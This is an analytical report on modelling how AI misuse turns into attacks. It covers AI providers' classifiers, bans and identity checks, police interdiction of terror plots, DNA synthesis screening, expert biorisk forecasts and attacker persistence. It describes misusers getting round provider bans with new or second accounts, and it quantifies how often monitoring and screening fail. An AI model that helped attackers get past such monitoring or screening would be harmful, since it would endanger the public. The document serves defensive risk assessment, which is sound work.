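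A provider with a good classifier can still miss most misusers if it has too few reviewers. If staff have time for only 2,000 of the 10,000 flags and choose them at random, they will see about two of the nine real cases, and the chance of noticing a misuser falls from 90% to 18%. Reading the most alarming flags first would help, but mainly against people who are open about their plans.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly uphold 1% of the false alarms, the provider bans about 8 misusers and 100 innocent people. A wrongly banned user can appeal, but a mistaken report may send police to an innocent person's home. Providers therefore have good reason to require stronger evidence to report a user than to ban one, but a stricter rule also leaves more real plots unreported, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows.

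A larger share of flagged users will be misusers if fewer people have access to the dangerous capability. Suppose a provider limits its most advanced biological help to 10,000 approved users, and all 10 misusers get approval. The same monitor would flag 9 misusers and 10 innocent people, so nearly half of those flagged would be misusers. Anthropic thinks programs for trusted users are the only safe way to offer such help, because a classifier often can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon.

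### What a ban achieves

In the conventional weapons section of its report, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the attacker, which shut down the whole operation. This definition covers only activity on Claude. Interdiction is a harder standard to meet because the attempt itself has to end or suffer a setback.

A ban is most likely to end an attempt if the attacker depends on that one model and gives up easily. In several published cases, the people involved did neither. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of the ban in May 2026 and was developing the service again within weeks. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude, and had also test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The Tumbler Ridge attacker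 had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

The faster a provider detects misuse, the more its bans delay an attacker who keeps coming back. Suppose a project needs 100 days of access and the attacker takes five days to return after each ban. If the provider takes 30 days to notice each new account, it bans the attacker three times and adds 15 days to the project. If it takes three days, it bans the attacker 33 times and adds 165 days. The uplift model counts these delays as evasion time, and whether the attacker keeps returning depends on their persistence.

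Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Knowing a user's identity lets a provider ban the person instead of an account, and name them if it reports the case to the police. Verification would also make the estimates in this section more reliable, since 29 accounts held by one person would count as one misuser.

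Identity checks reveal much less about a user's intent than about who the user is. The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases were affiliated with real institutions, and the company does not claim they meant harm. Someone planning a first attack may have a clean record and a valid passport. If a provider checks identities only after something looks suspicious, the checks also don't protect against people who never raise suspicion.

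The share of attempts that a provider stops can therefore be much smaller than the share it notices. Suppose a provider notices 60% of attempts. Bans end 30% of the attempts it notices, and its reports to the police end another 5%. The provider then stops 0.6 × 0.35, or 21%, of all attempts, so the pass-through probability is 79%. Treating every detection as a success would put that probability at 40%. If identity checks raised the share ended by bans from 30% to 50%, the pass-through probability would fall to 67%. A separate term for the police must leave out arrests that follow a provider's report, because they are already counted here.

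## How often do police and intelligence services stop an attack in preparation?

In the United States, the authorities and the public have stopped roughly four in five known jihadist plots, but fewer than two in five of those by people who truly acted alone. Analysts can't use either share directly in a risk estimate, because the records leave out plots that nobody noticed and include some that would never have led to an attack. The shares also don't show how often plots would be stopped if preparation became faster, and faster preparation is one of the main ways AI could change the risk.

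### What happened to known plots

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Outside interventions wholly or partly foiled 82% of them. Fifteen succeeded completely and another ten had some success.

Two other counts give nearly the same share. *The Origins of America's Jihadists* (Jenkins, 2017) lists 86 plots and 22 attacks since September 2001. If the two lists don't overlap, about 80% of the 108 cases never became attacks. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) found 35 plots, of which 28 (80%) ended in arrest and seven in an attempted or completed attack. The three counts must share many cases, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent counts would be.

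Lone attackers succeeded much more often than other plotters. START found that 63.2% of lone wolves and possible lone wolves had some success. That percentage matches 12 out of 19, which would leave 13 partly or wholly successful plots among the other 102, or 13%. The overall rate of 21% would therefore be too low by a factor of three for a lone attacker. The choice of weapon may explain some of the gap, since the successful plots included more armed assaults and the foiled ones more bombings. A shooting can take very little preparation, while a long laboratory project would give the police more time to stop a lone attacker.

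Surveillance was the main reason for failure in 36% of foiled plots, informants in 29%, and tips from the community or family in 17%. Of the 114 plots with enough information to tell when they were discovered, 61 came to light when the plotters first communicated their intent, and 30 only when they were carrying out the attack.

Early discovery makes the 82% harder to interpret. In 12 of those 61 cases, investigators let the plot run until the plotters tried to carry it out, mostly with inert weapons from undercover officers. *American Jihadi Terrorism*, which compares homicides with unsuccessful plots, notes civil liberties groups' objection that people who plan attacks alongside informants may be quite unlike real terrorists. If a third of the roughly 99 foiled plots would have fizzled out without an informant, leaving those 33 out would lower the share foiled to 75%. Intelligence agencies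 may also stop plots without telling the public, which would make the true share higher.

### Chemical and biological plots

Righetti estimates operational success from cases closer to the ones AI companies worry about, using START's database of terrorists and other violent groups who pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of 581 recorded attempts, Righetti counts 263 (45%) that succeeded in obtaining a weapon. The success rate is 26% for individuals (21 of 82), 20% for biological agents (26 of 130) and 21% for individuals seeking biological agents (10 of 48).

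Righetti's figures may count attacks as successes. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), START's own account of the database, reports 593 events, of which 284 (48%) were attacks or attempted attacks. For biological agents, it reports 28 attacks in about 132 events (21%). Both shares are very close to Righetti's, and Binder's table labels them "success". If Righetti's figures mean the same thing, a plotter arrested with a finished poison counts as a failure. The figures would then be a better guide to policing than to how easily people obtain weapons. They would still not measure harm, since public sources confirm deaths from the agent in only 65 of the 284 attacks.

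The database probably overstates how often plots succeed, because attacks are easier to observe than abandoned plans. All 22 of its anti-abortion events were attacks, compared with two of its 22 right-wing events. Some anti-abortion plotters probably gave up without leaving a public trace. Binder also finds that at least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency, so those cases are weak evidence about a lone attacker in a country at peace.

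The figure of 10 out of 48 looks like the best match for a lone biological attacker, but only 13 of the 48 cases involved something other than a toxin. Toxins such as ricin don't spread from person to person, so most of these people weren't trying to start an epidemic. The sample is also small, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 34%. Righetti also points out an error in the other direction, because general biological equipment may be easier to get than the closely monitored substances in many of the recorded cases.

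Some plots in the database failed because the plotters themselves abandoned them. Binder knows of 32 such plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plan, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft and went back to a chemical plan, which the authorities then stopped. A switch to conventional weapons can count as a success in a model of biological risk, but not in a model of all terrorist harm. Where the authorities did intervene, *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* found that surveillance and searches on probable cause commonly led to the interdiction, and that in other cases the reason for it was unknown.

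Success rates in Righetti's other comparisons depend heavily on the reference class. Two of 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War injured or killed the target (6%), while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded (78%). Righetti treats the assassination rate as a lower bound, because presidents have exceptional protection, and the heist rate as an upper bound, because the robbers were well resourced and the researchers picked notable cases.

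### How often plotters give themselves away

Leakage means revealing an attack to other people beforehand. Righetti cites three studies of leakage by lone actors. Schuurman and colleagues found that 26% divulged specific intentions, and Ellis and colleagues found that 21% shared some details of the planned attack. Hamm and Spaaij found some kind of leakage in 76% of cases. Much of the difference between these figures probably comes from the definitions, because a vague threat could count as leakage in the broadest sense without revealing a plan.

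Righetti treats leaking specific information as a proxy for operational failure, which gives a success rate of at most about 75%. But a leak ends a plot only if someone reports it and the police act in time. Suppose a quarter of leaks reach the police, who stop 80% of the plots they hear about this way. Leaks then stop 15% of plots if 76% of plotters leak, and 4% if 21% do.

An FBI study of 52 people who carried out lone attacks between 1972 and 2015 suggests that many leaks do not stop the attack. HSToday reports that in a quarter of the cases, at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation. If leaks usually led to arrest, they should be much rarer among people who went on to attack than in samples that include foiled plots. The share was about the same (26%) in Schuurman's sample, which included foiled plots, although the two studies define leakage differently.

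Studies of leakage can underestimate how often people planning attacks tell others, because a friend who heard about a plan may never admit it. They can also overestimate leakage if the sample includes people whom the police caught because they talked.

### Plots as a queue

Kaplan (2010), in *Terror Queues*, uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate the number of undetected terror plots. In his model, the plots are the customers, and undercover agents or informants are the servers. A plot joins the queue when someone starts planning it and leaves when it becomes an attack or an agent detects it. The agent then stays with that plot and can't look for others until it is interdicted.

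The model uses these symbols:

- α is the number of new plots per year.
- μ is the yearly rate at which an undetected plot becomes an attack, so planning takes 1/μ years on average.
- δ is the detection rate per plot for each free agent.
- ρ is the yearly rate at which detected plots end in interdiction.
- f is the total number of agents.
- x and y are the numbers of undetected and detected plots.

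Each detected plot occupies one agent, which leaves f − y agents free. The numbers of plots change as follows:

dx/dt = α − μx − δx(f − y)

dy/dt = δx(f − y) − ρy

In the steady state, both rates of change are zero, so adding the equations gives α = μx + ρy. Every new plot ends in either an attack or an interdiction, so the probability of interdiction is ρy/α. Kaplan assumes that agents always stop a plot they have detected and that all other plots succeed.

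In Kaplan's hypothetical example, plotters start 100 plots a year and need a year to carry one out. There are 30 agents, δ is 0.1, and interdiction takes three months after detection. The model settles at 40 undetected plots and 15 detected ones, with 60 interdictions and 40 attacks a year. An agency can't observe undetected plots, but it can estimate their number from how many of its agents are busy. In this example, every two extra busy agents imply about one extra undetected plot.

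By the same equations, if plotters need six months instead of a year to plan, the share of plots interdicted falls from 60% to about 48%, and attacks rise from 40 to 52 a year. The share would fall further, to 43%, but agents who catch fewer plots have more time to search for others.

More plots, by contrast, take up more of the agents' time. If the number of new plots doubles to 200 and planning still takes a year, the share interdicted falls to 44% because more agents are busy. Attacks nearly triple, from 40 to 112. A risk estimate that doubled the attempts but kept the chance of interdiction the same would predict only 80. This problem applies to any scenario in which AI draws in new attackers.

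Agents also waste time on plots that don't exist. Kaplan illustrates this with suicide bombings in Israel between 2000 and 2007, when an average of 19 attacks a year succeeded and 66 were interdicted, an interdiction rate of 77.6%. That rate comes directly from Israeli security data, some of it unpublished. For the rest of the illustration, Kaplan assumes that there are 50 teams of agents, that an attack takes three months to plan, and that only one in ten of the plots that teams pursue to the end is real. On these assumptions, there are about five undetected plots at any time, and 37 of the 50 teams are following false leads. Without false leads, the same teams would interdict about 95% of plots, leaving four or five successful attacks a year instead of 19.

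Hiring more agents helps, but each additional agent helps less than the last. Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) extended the model to weigh the damage from attacks against the cost of preventing them, and found that the best number of agents is not proportional to the number of undetected plots.

Kaplan's later work on American jihadists needs no secret data about agents. Court records rarely show exactly when a plot began, so Kaplan set an earliest start date e and a latest start date l for each of 30 plots, and treated all dates in between as equally likely. If a plot ended on date c, the likelihood of that observation is

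[S(c − l) − S(c − e)] / (l − e)

where S(t) is the share of plots that last longer than t. After a correction for plots that ended outside the study period, the average duration is 270 days, and 95% of plots last between 33 and 750 days.

The average number of plots under way at any one time is the number that start each year multiplied by their average duration in years. With 35 plots in 9.8 years and an average duration of 0.74 years, this gives 2.6. The estimate excludes plots that fizzled out, so it doesn't cover everyone who was planning an attack.

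### Faster preparation leaves less time for detection

Righetti's detection rate for lone actors is based on *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2014). The study found that lone actors were arrested an average of more than 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for members of groups. The research organisation CNA (2025) also reports that lone actors are harder to catch.

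These averages imply detection rates of 0.19 a year for lone actors and 0.99 a year for groups. Kaplan's plots provide a rough check. They lasted 0.74 years on average, so they ended at a rate of 1.35 a year. Arrests made up 80% of the endings, which gives an arrest rate of about 1.08 a year. This is close to the rate for groups, and the calculation also accounts for plots that ended in attacks.

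With a constant detection rate, the chance of interdiction depends on preparation time as follows.

| Preparation time | Lone actor | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17% | 63% |
| 6 months | 9% | 39% |
| 3 months | 5% | 22% |

If AI cuts preparation from 12 months to three and policing stays the same, the probability that a group's attempt gets through more than doubles, from 37% to 78%. For lone actors it rises only from 83% to 95%, because police rarely stop them even when preparation takes 12 months. AI could have a larger effect by letting one person do work that used to take a group. Even if preparation still took 12 months, that would raise the probability from 37% to 83%.

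Both rates are probably too high, because they come only from people who were caught. If half of all groups were invisible to the police, the average time to arrest would still be 370 days, but the chance of catching a group within a year would be 31% instead of 63%.

The 1,900 days also cover more than a single plot. Lone actors made up 6% of the 314 people in the data, or about 19, but were responsible for 65 incidents, an average of more than three each. For some of them, the time to arrest must include attacks they had already carried out, so the arrest could only prevent later ones. Smith and colleagues found no difference between lone actors and groups in the length of the planning process, so the gap between 370 and 1,900 days mostly reflects how long people remained at large.

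A constant rate may be wrong for short plots as well. On a curve fitted to Kaplan's durations, 14% of plots end within 90 days, by arrest or attack, compared with 28% at a constant rate with the same average. If arrests follow the same pattern, cutting preparation to three months would reduce interdiction by more than the table shows.

But the table would exaggerate the effect of speed if detection depends on what plotters do rather than on how long they take. Smith and colleagues recorded 2.5 preparatory acts per incident for lone actors and 8.4 for groups, many of them meetings that give the police a chance to infiltrate. If each act has a 10% chance of being detected, the police catch 23% of lone actors and 59% of groups, close to the 12-month figures in the table. Doing the same acts in a quarter of the time would then leave the chance of interdiction unchanged. AI would lower that chance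 only by making some of the acts unnecessary. If the plotter used a monitored model, each conversation would be a new act that the provider could notice and report.

The risk of detection probably depends on both time and individual acts, since surveillance continues but a suspicious purchase happens once. An analyst can represent both by multiplying the chance of escaping notice over time by the chance of escaping notice at each act. But if the analyst fits both rates to the same arrests, the product counts those arrests twice.

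### Why cybercrime needs a different calculation

Police have little chance of interrupting a cyberattack that takes hours. At the group detection rate of 0.99 a year, the chance of detecting a three-hour intrusion while it is under way is about 0.03%. Arrests therefore matter mainly because they reduce the number of later attempts.

An arrest rate per crime can therefore look negligible even when each criminal has a meaningful risk of arrest. Suppose the police make one arrest for every 300 reported attacks, and victims report a fifth of attacks. The police then make one arrest per 1,500 attacks, a rate of 0.07%. If each criminal carries out 150 attacks a year, the police make one arrest a year for every ten criminals.

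As with terrorism, the effect of AI that speeds up attacks depends on whether the risk of arrest grows with the number of attacks or with time. For example, a criminal who makes 20 attacks a year, each with a 0.5% chance of arrest, makes 200 attacks on average over ten years before being arrested. If AI raises the rate to 100 attacks a year and the risk per attack stays the same, the criminal still makes 200 attacks on average, but in two years. If the risk is instead about 10% a year regardless of the number of attacks, the average rises to around 1,000.

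The police can also disrupt a whole group by seizing its servers in a takedown. The benefit depends on how much attacks fall and for how long. A takedown that halves a group's attacks for ten weeks prevents about 10% of its attacks for the year. If members carry out half of those attacks for other groups instead, the real reduction is about 5%, and an analyst who tracked only the original group would overestimate the benefit by a factor of two.

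## How much do controls on dangerous materials reduce the risk?

A supplier that refuses to sell what an attacker needs can stop an attempt that the police never hear about. Researchers have studied this most closely for synthetic DNA. In a 2025 survey, experts expected mandatory DNA screening and AI safeguards together to remove most of the epidemic risk that AI would add. This combined forecast does not show how much of the reduction would come from screening. In an audit, almost every supplier tested filled orders that screening is meant to stop.

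### What a supplier checks

Laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence, or make it themselves on a benchtop synthesizer. Screening software compares each order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also screens the customer, checking who they are and, if the software flags the order, whether they have a legitimate use for it. The supplier can then fill, refuse or report the order.

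The first screening software dates to the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists made poliovirus from scratch, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Companies adopted it voluntarily. The largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree on common rules for screening orders and keeping records. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major providers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

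Screening can lower a risk estimate because a refusal withholds the material and a report may lead the police to a plot they would otherwise have missed. An analyst should count any resulting arrest only once, as with reports from AI providers.

### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy for federally funded research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that an approved screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules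 can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and verify screeners against them. The requirements take effect in stages, the last in October 2027.

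The policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, but this is a poor measure of the gap for a risk model because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy affects such a person mainly if suppliers extend the same checks to all their customers. Some may do so to avoid running two systems, but the policy does not require it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the requirement to the private market.

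The European Union may be the first to make synthetic DNA screening mandatory. Mehta and Hopkins list its proposed Biotech Act as under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027. The act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. The United Kingdom has had detailed screening guidance since October 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

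Large suppliers generally support binding rules on screening. They have a commercial reason to, since without them a company that pays for screening has to compete with companies that don't. Researchers, national security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Specialists have welcomed the new American policy on synthetic DNA, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST has the money for all its new duties. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and would like more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

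### Coverage and test results

Screening synthesis orders reduces risk only if the supplier does it and the check works. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. That is less than 10% of companies but probably a much larger share of orders, because big suppliers are more likely to screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. Their estimate assumes rules that cover the whole American market, which the November policy does not provide.

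Zakaria and colleagues cite an audit in which 36 of 38 providers shipped orders that screening is meant to stop. The 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test, so membership made little difference. Even if the 38 were a random sample of providers, the share that would fail the same test could be from about 82% to 99%.

Putting 95% straight into a risk model as the pass-through probability would be a mistake. The audit used one kind of order and was run by people who knew a good deal about screening. A novice might do worse. The providers were also working under largely voluntary rules, so we can learn little from the audit about how they would perform under inspections and penalties. It does show that a company's promise to screen is weak evidence that it will stop a dangerous order.

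Major providers updated their screening software after other researchers found weaknesses in it. The updates helped, but it is unclear how much. Zakaria and colleagues report that in later tests of updated software, results varied by tool and significant problems remained. An analyst therefore shouldn't apply the best tool's score to the whole industry. NIST plans to test both screeners and suppliers, which could produce a better estimate.

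*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes targets for 2030 proposed by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. Under these targets, more than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screen, 90% of those catch a dangerous order, and an attacker places one order with a company chosen at random, the chance of being stopped is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the pass-through probability is 28%. The calculation fails for an attacker who knows which companies are lax, so another target is to keep attackers uncertain about which ones are.

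### What experts expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, instead asked people to forecast the risk with and without such measures. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Righetti also wrote the GovAI model, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

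In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised that estimate for 13 hypothetical advances in AI. Finally, they assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and estimated the risk with different protective measures in place.

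The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if two sets of measures were also in place. The first would require leading AI models to be proprietary, without public weights, and to have safeguards against jailbreaks. The second would legally require DNA suppliers in major economies to screen customers and orders. Together, they also brought the estimate close to baseline if AI enabled 10% of non-experts to make influenza.

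AI therefore adds 0.95 percentage points, and the measures remove 0.85 of them:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.89

On these figures, the measures remove about 89% of the added risk. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the question's minimum, the measures would prevent an average of 850 deaths a year.

The 0.4% forecast applies to a world with much stricter rules than today's. The 89% would be an estimate of current protection only if the United States, the EU and Britain had already made screening mandatory for every supplier.

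The figure also covers AI safeguards and screening together. If they worked independently and each let through the same share of the added risk, each would have to remove about 68% of it, leaving about 10% (0.32 × 0.32). If screening removed only half, AI safeguards would have to remove 79%. If mandatory screening performed as badly as the audited providers did, AI safeguards would have to account for nearly all of the reduction. Experts who accept the audit and still forecast 0.4% must expect either that mandatory screening will be far better than voluntary screening or that AI safeguards will be very good.

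### Why 89% is not a pass-through probability

Subtracting 89% from 100% does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that an attempt gets past both measures. One reason is that screening also stops attackers who don't use AI, so the baseline would fall too. If mandatory screening cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would account for 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4% instead of 0.1, and the measures would have removed 79% of the 0.95 points that AI added. In the extreme case where the baseline fell to zero, they would have removed only 58%.

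Screening is unlikely to eliminate the baseline, partly because some epidemics could start by accident. Screening orders would do little to prevent a leak from a laboratory that is authorized to hold the virus. In a later survey by the same institute, "human-caused" included accidental releases.

An analyst can compare total risks instead of dividing them into baseline and added parts. The measures reduce the total risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, so 32% of it remains. That is the right factor to apply to an estimate that already includes AI and every other cause of an epidemic. Applying 11% to the same estimate would give 0.14%, which is less than half the baseline risk without any advance in AI.

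The 0.3% baseline is the median expert's overall forecast for 2028, so it isn't quite a forecast without AI. It should include some chance that AI has advanced by then and some chance that governments have made screening mandatory. Suppose an expert gave a 10% chance to the scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza. For the overall risk to be 0.3%, the risk in all other scenarios would have to average about 0.19%. AI would then add 1.06 percentage points rather than 0.95, and the measures would remove 80% of that increase.

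Medians cause another problem, because the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the next. An example with three invented experts shows this.

| Expert | Baseline | With AI | With AI and both measures | Added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 59% |
| B | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.35% | 78% |
| C | 0.35% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 67% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 67% |

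The three risk medians are the same as in the survey. Subtracting them gives 89%, but none of the three experts believes that the measures would remove more than 78%. In other cases, most experts may expect a larger reduction than the medians imply. The right method is to calculate the reduction for each expert first and then take the median.

### How good are the forecasters?

The institute later compared forecasts with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some of them without their biological safeguards. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.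 The table gives the median predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row match five successes among 76 people and four among 77. With so few successes, the true rate with AI could be from about 1% to 13%. The overall forecast of 27% for the AI group was therefore clearly too high, but the forecast of 12% for the internet group could have been right if the novices did worse than expected by chance. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both groups, although there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

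Experts in the earlier survey, by contrast, underestimated AI's progress on written tests. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They had also forecast a 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic if AI reached that level, yet the later group's median forecast was still 0.3%. The gap between the forecasts gives some reason to doubt the 1.5% figure, although the two groups were different people and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Before a model achieves a given test score, people may overestimate how much it would change their minds about the risk.

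The laboratory trial is also no longer a good guide to what AI can do, because models have improved greatly since mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could help people with limited biology training perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. Those tasks do not require the hands-on skill that Active Site tested. After learning the laboratory trial's results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

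Participants' forecasts of epidemic risk changed only modestly after they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. People who had predicted the trial most accurately were slightly less concerned about epidemics, starting at 0.18% and ending at 0.10%. Forecasts also moved closer together, but this may be partly because participants had seen one another's answers.

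The forecasts agree closely on how risk rises with novices' success. When asked to suppose that 5%, 25% or 50% of novices in a future trial succeeded with AI, the later group gave median risks of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.3%. These figures closely fit a constant risk of 0.19% plus 0.022 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who succeed. The last figure is also close to the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza. The forecasters evidently think that much of today's risk does not depend on novices and that the rest grows in proportion to novices' success rate, though they could all be wrong in the same way.

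None of this tests the forecast that matters most here. Active Site gave its participants all the materials they needed, so the trial didn't test whether a supplier would have refused to sell them those materials. Waiting to see whether such an epidemic happens won't help much either, because the chance of a decade without one is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 88% if it is 1.25%.

The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people expect the two measures together to remove more than half of the risk AI would add. It cannot provide the pass-through probability of DNA screening. An analyst would do better to estimate that probability from the share of suppliers that screen and how often they stop test orders, and use the survey only to check that the estimate is not very far from expert opinion.

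## How do an attacker's persistence and resources change the chance of success?

An attacker who keeps trying may get past even a barrier that stops 99% of tries, unless each failure risks an arrest.

### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with chance s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 20 tries and 87% after 200. By this calculation, anyone who keeps trying eventually succeeds, which can't be right for an attacker who might get caught.

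Now suppose each try also has a chance d of ending the attempt, and that a try which does neither changes nothing. Let P be the chance of eventual success. The attacker either succeeds on the next try or, with chance 1 − s − d, faces the same situation again:

P = s + (1 − s − d)P

Suppose each try has a probability s of succeeding and a probability d of getting the attacker caught, which ends the attempts. An attacker who never gives up then succeeds with probability P = s/(s + d), which is 20% if s is 1% and d is 4%. An attacker who gives up after n tries succeeds with probability P × [1 − (1 − s − d)^n], which is 13% for 20 tries.

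| Tries before giving up | Success if nobody can end the attempt | Success if each try has a 4% chance of ending it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 13% |
| 200 | 87% | 20% |

Detection hardly matters against attackers who would give up after five tries, but it largely determines whether persistent ones succeed. Which improvement is more useful therefore depends on the attacker's persistence. Against someone who never gives up, halving the chance of success per try (s) and doubling the chance of detection per try (d) are equally good, and each cuts the overall chance of success from 20% to 11%. Against someone who stops after five tries, halving s cuts it from 4.5% to 2.3%, while doubling d cuts it only to 4.2%.

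The formula assumes that an intervention ends an attempt for good, but many don't. Users can come back after an account ban, for example. An attacker who can make five runs, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). If the attacker can restart without limit, d should include only the interventions that end the attempt permanently. If nine out of ten interventions are bans from which the attacker returns, d is 0.4% instead of 4%, and the chance of eventual success is 1/1.4, or 71%. AI that speeds up tries also lowers d per try if the risk of arrest depends on time.

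### What independence hides

The formulas treat every try as independent, with the same chance of success. One problem with this is that attackers differ. Suppose a tenth of them succeed on 10% of tries and the rest can never succeed. The average chance of success on a first try is still 1%, but with d at 4%, only 7% of attackers ever succeed, instead of 20%, because extra tries don't help the other nine-tenths.

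Learning has the opposite effect, because practice can make later tries more likely to succeed. In Righetti's illustration, one month allows one try with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries with a combined 50% chance. Three independent tries at 10% would give only 27%, so the illustration assumes that people improve considerably with practice. Speed also matters, because fewer people will spend three months than one. Of ten people willing to spend a month, only two would spend three, so the expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50%, or 1.8. If AI lets people fit all three tries into the first month, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number of successes rises to five. With independent tries, it would rise only from 1.3 to 2.7.

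Defenders also learn from failed attempts, which may show a provider which weakness to repair and so make the next attempt less likely to succeed. It's hard to say in general which effect is largest, so an analyst should prefer a record of when testers succeeded to an estimate that compounds a single success rate over many attempts.

### How long people keep trying

The number of times an attacker tries depends on their persistence. Righetti estimates persistence for lone actors who want to make a biological weapon, starting with those who put in at least a month of effort.

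| Time invested | Share of people still trying | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% |

The table follows the rule that half of the remaining people drop out each time the duration doubles, so the monthly dropout rate falls over time. Half of those who reach one month quit during the next month, compared with only about 8% of those who reach a year.

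The time-based uplift model needs this kind of distribution, which suggests that delays work best on short projects. Three extra months would halve the number of people who finish a three-month project but cut the number who finish a twelve-month project by only a fifth.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. Rose Hadshar, a researcher working with Righetti, estimated how long 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had lasted. At least 46% lasted three months and 23% lasted a year. For 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives, the figures were 67% and 7%. Many of these plots ended in arrest, so the plotters might have continued for longer, and a persistence curve fitted to the plots already includes some of the effect of policing. On the other hand, someone who loses interest after five weeks is unlikely to appear in any list of plots. In a survey, experts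 and forecasters gave a median of about 5% to 8% for lasting a year. For three months, Righetti reports their median as about 35% in one table and 50% in another. As a sanity check, Righetti also looked at diets and New Year's resolutions, which about two thirds of people kept up for three months.

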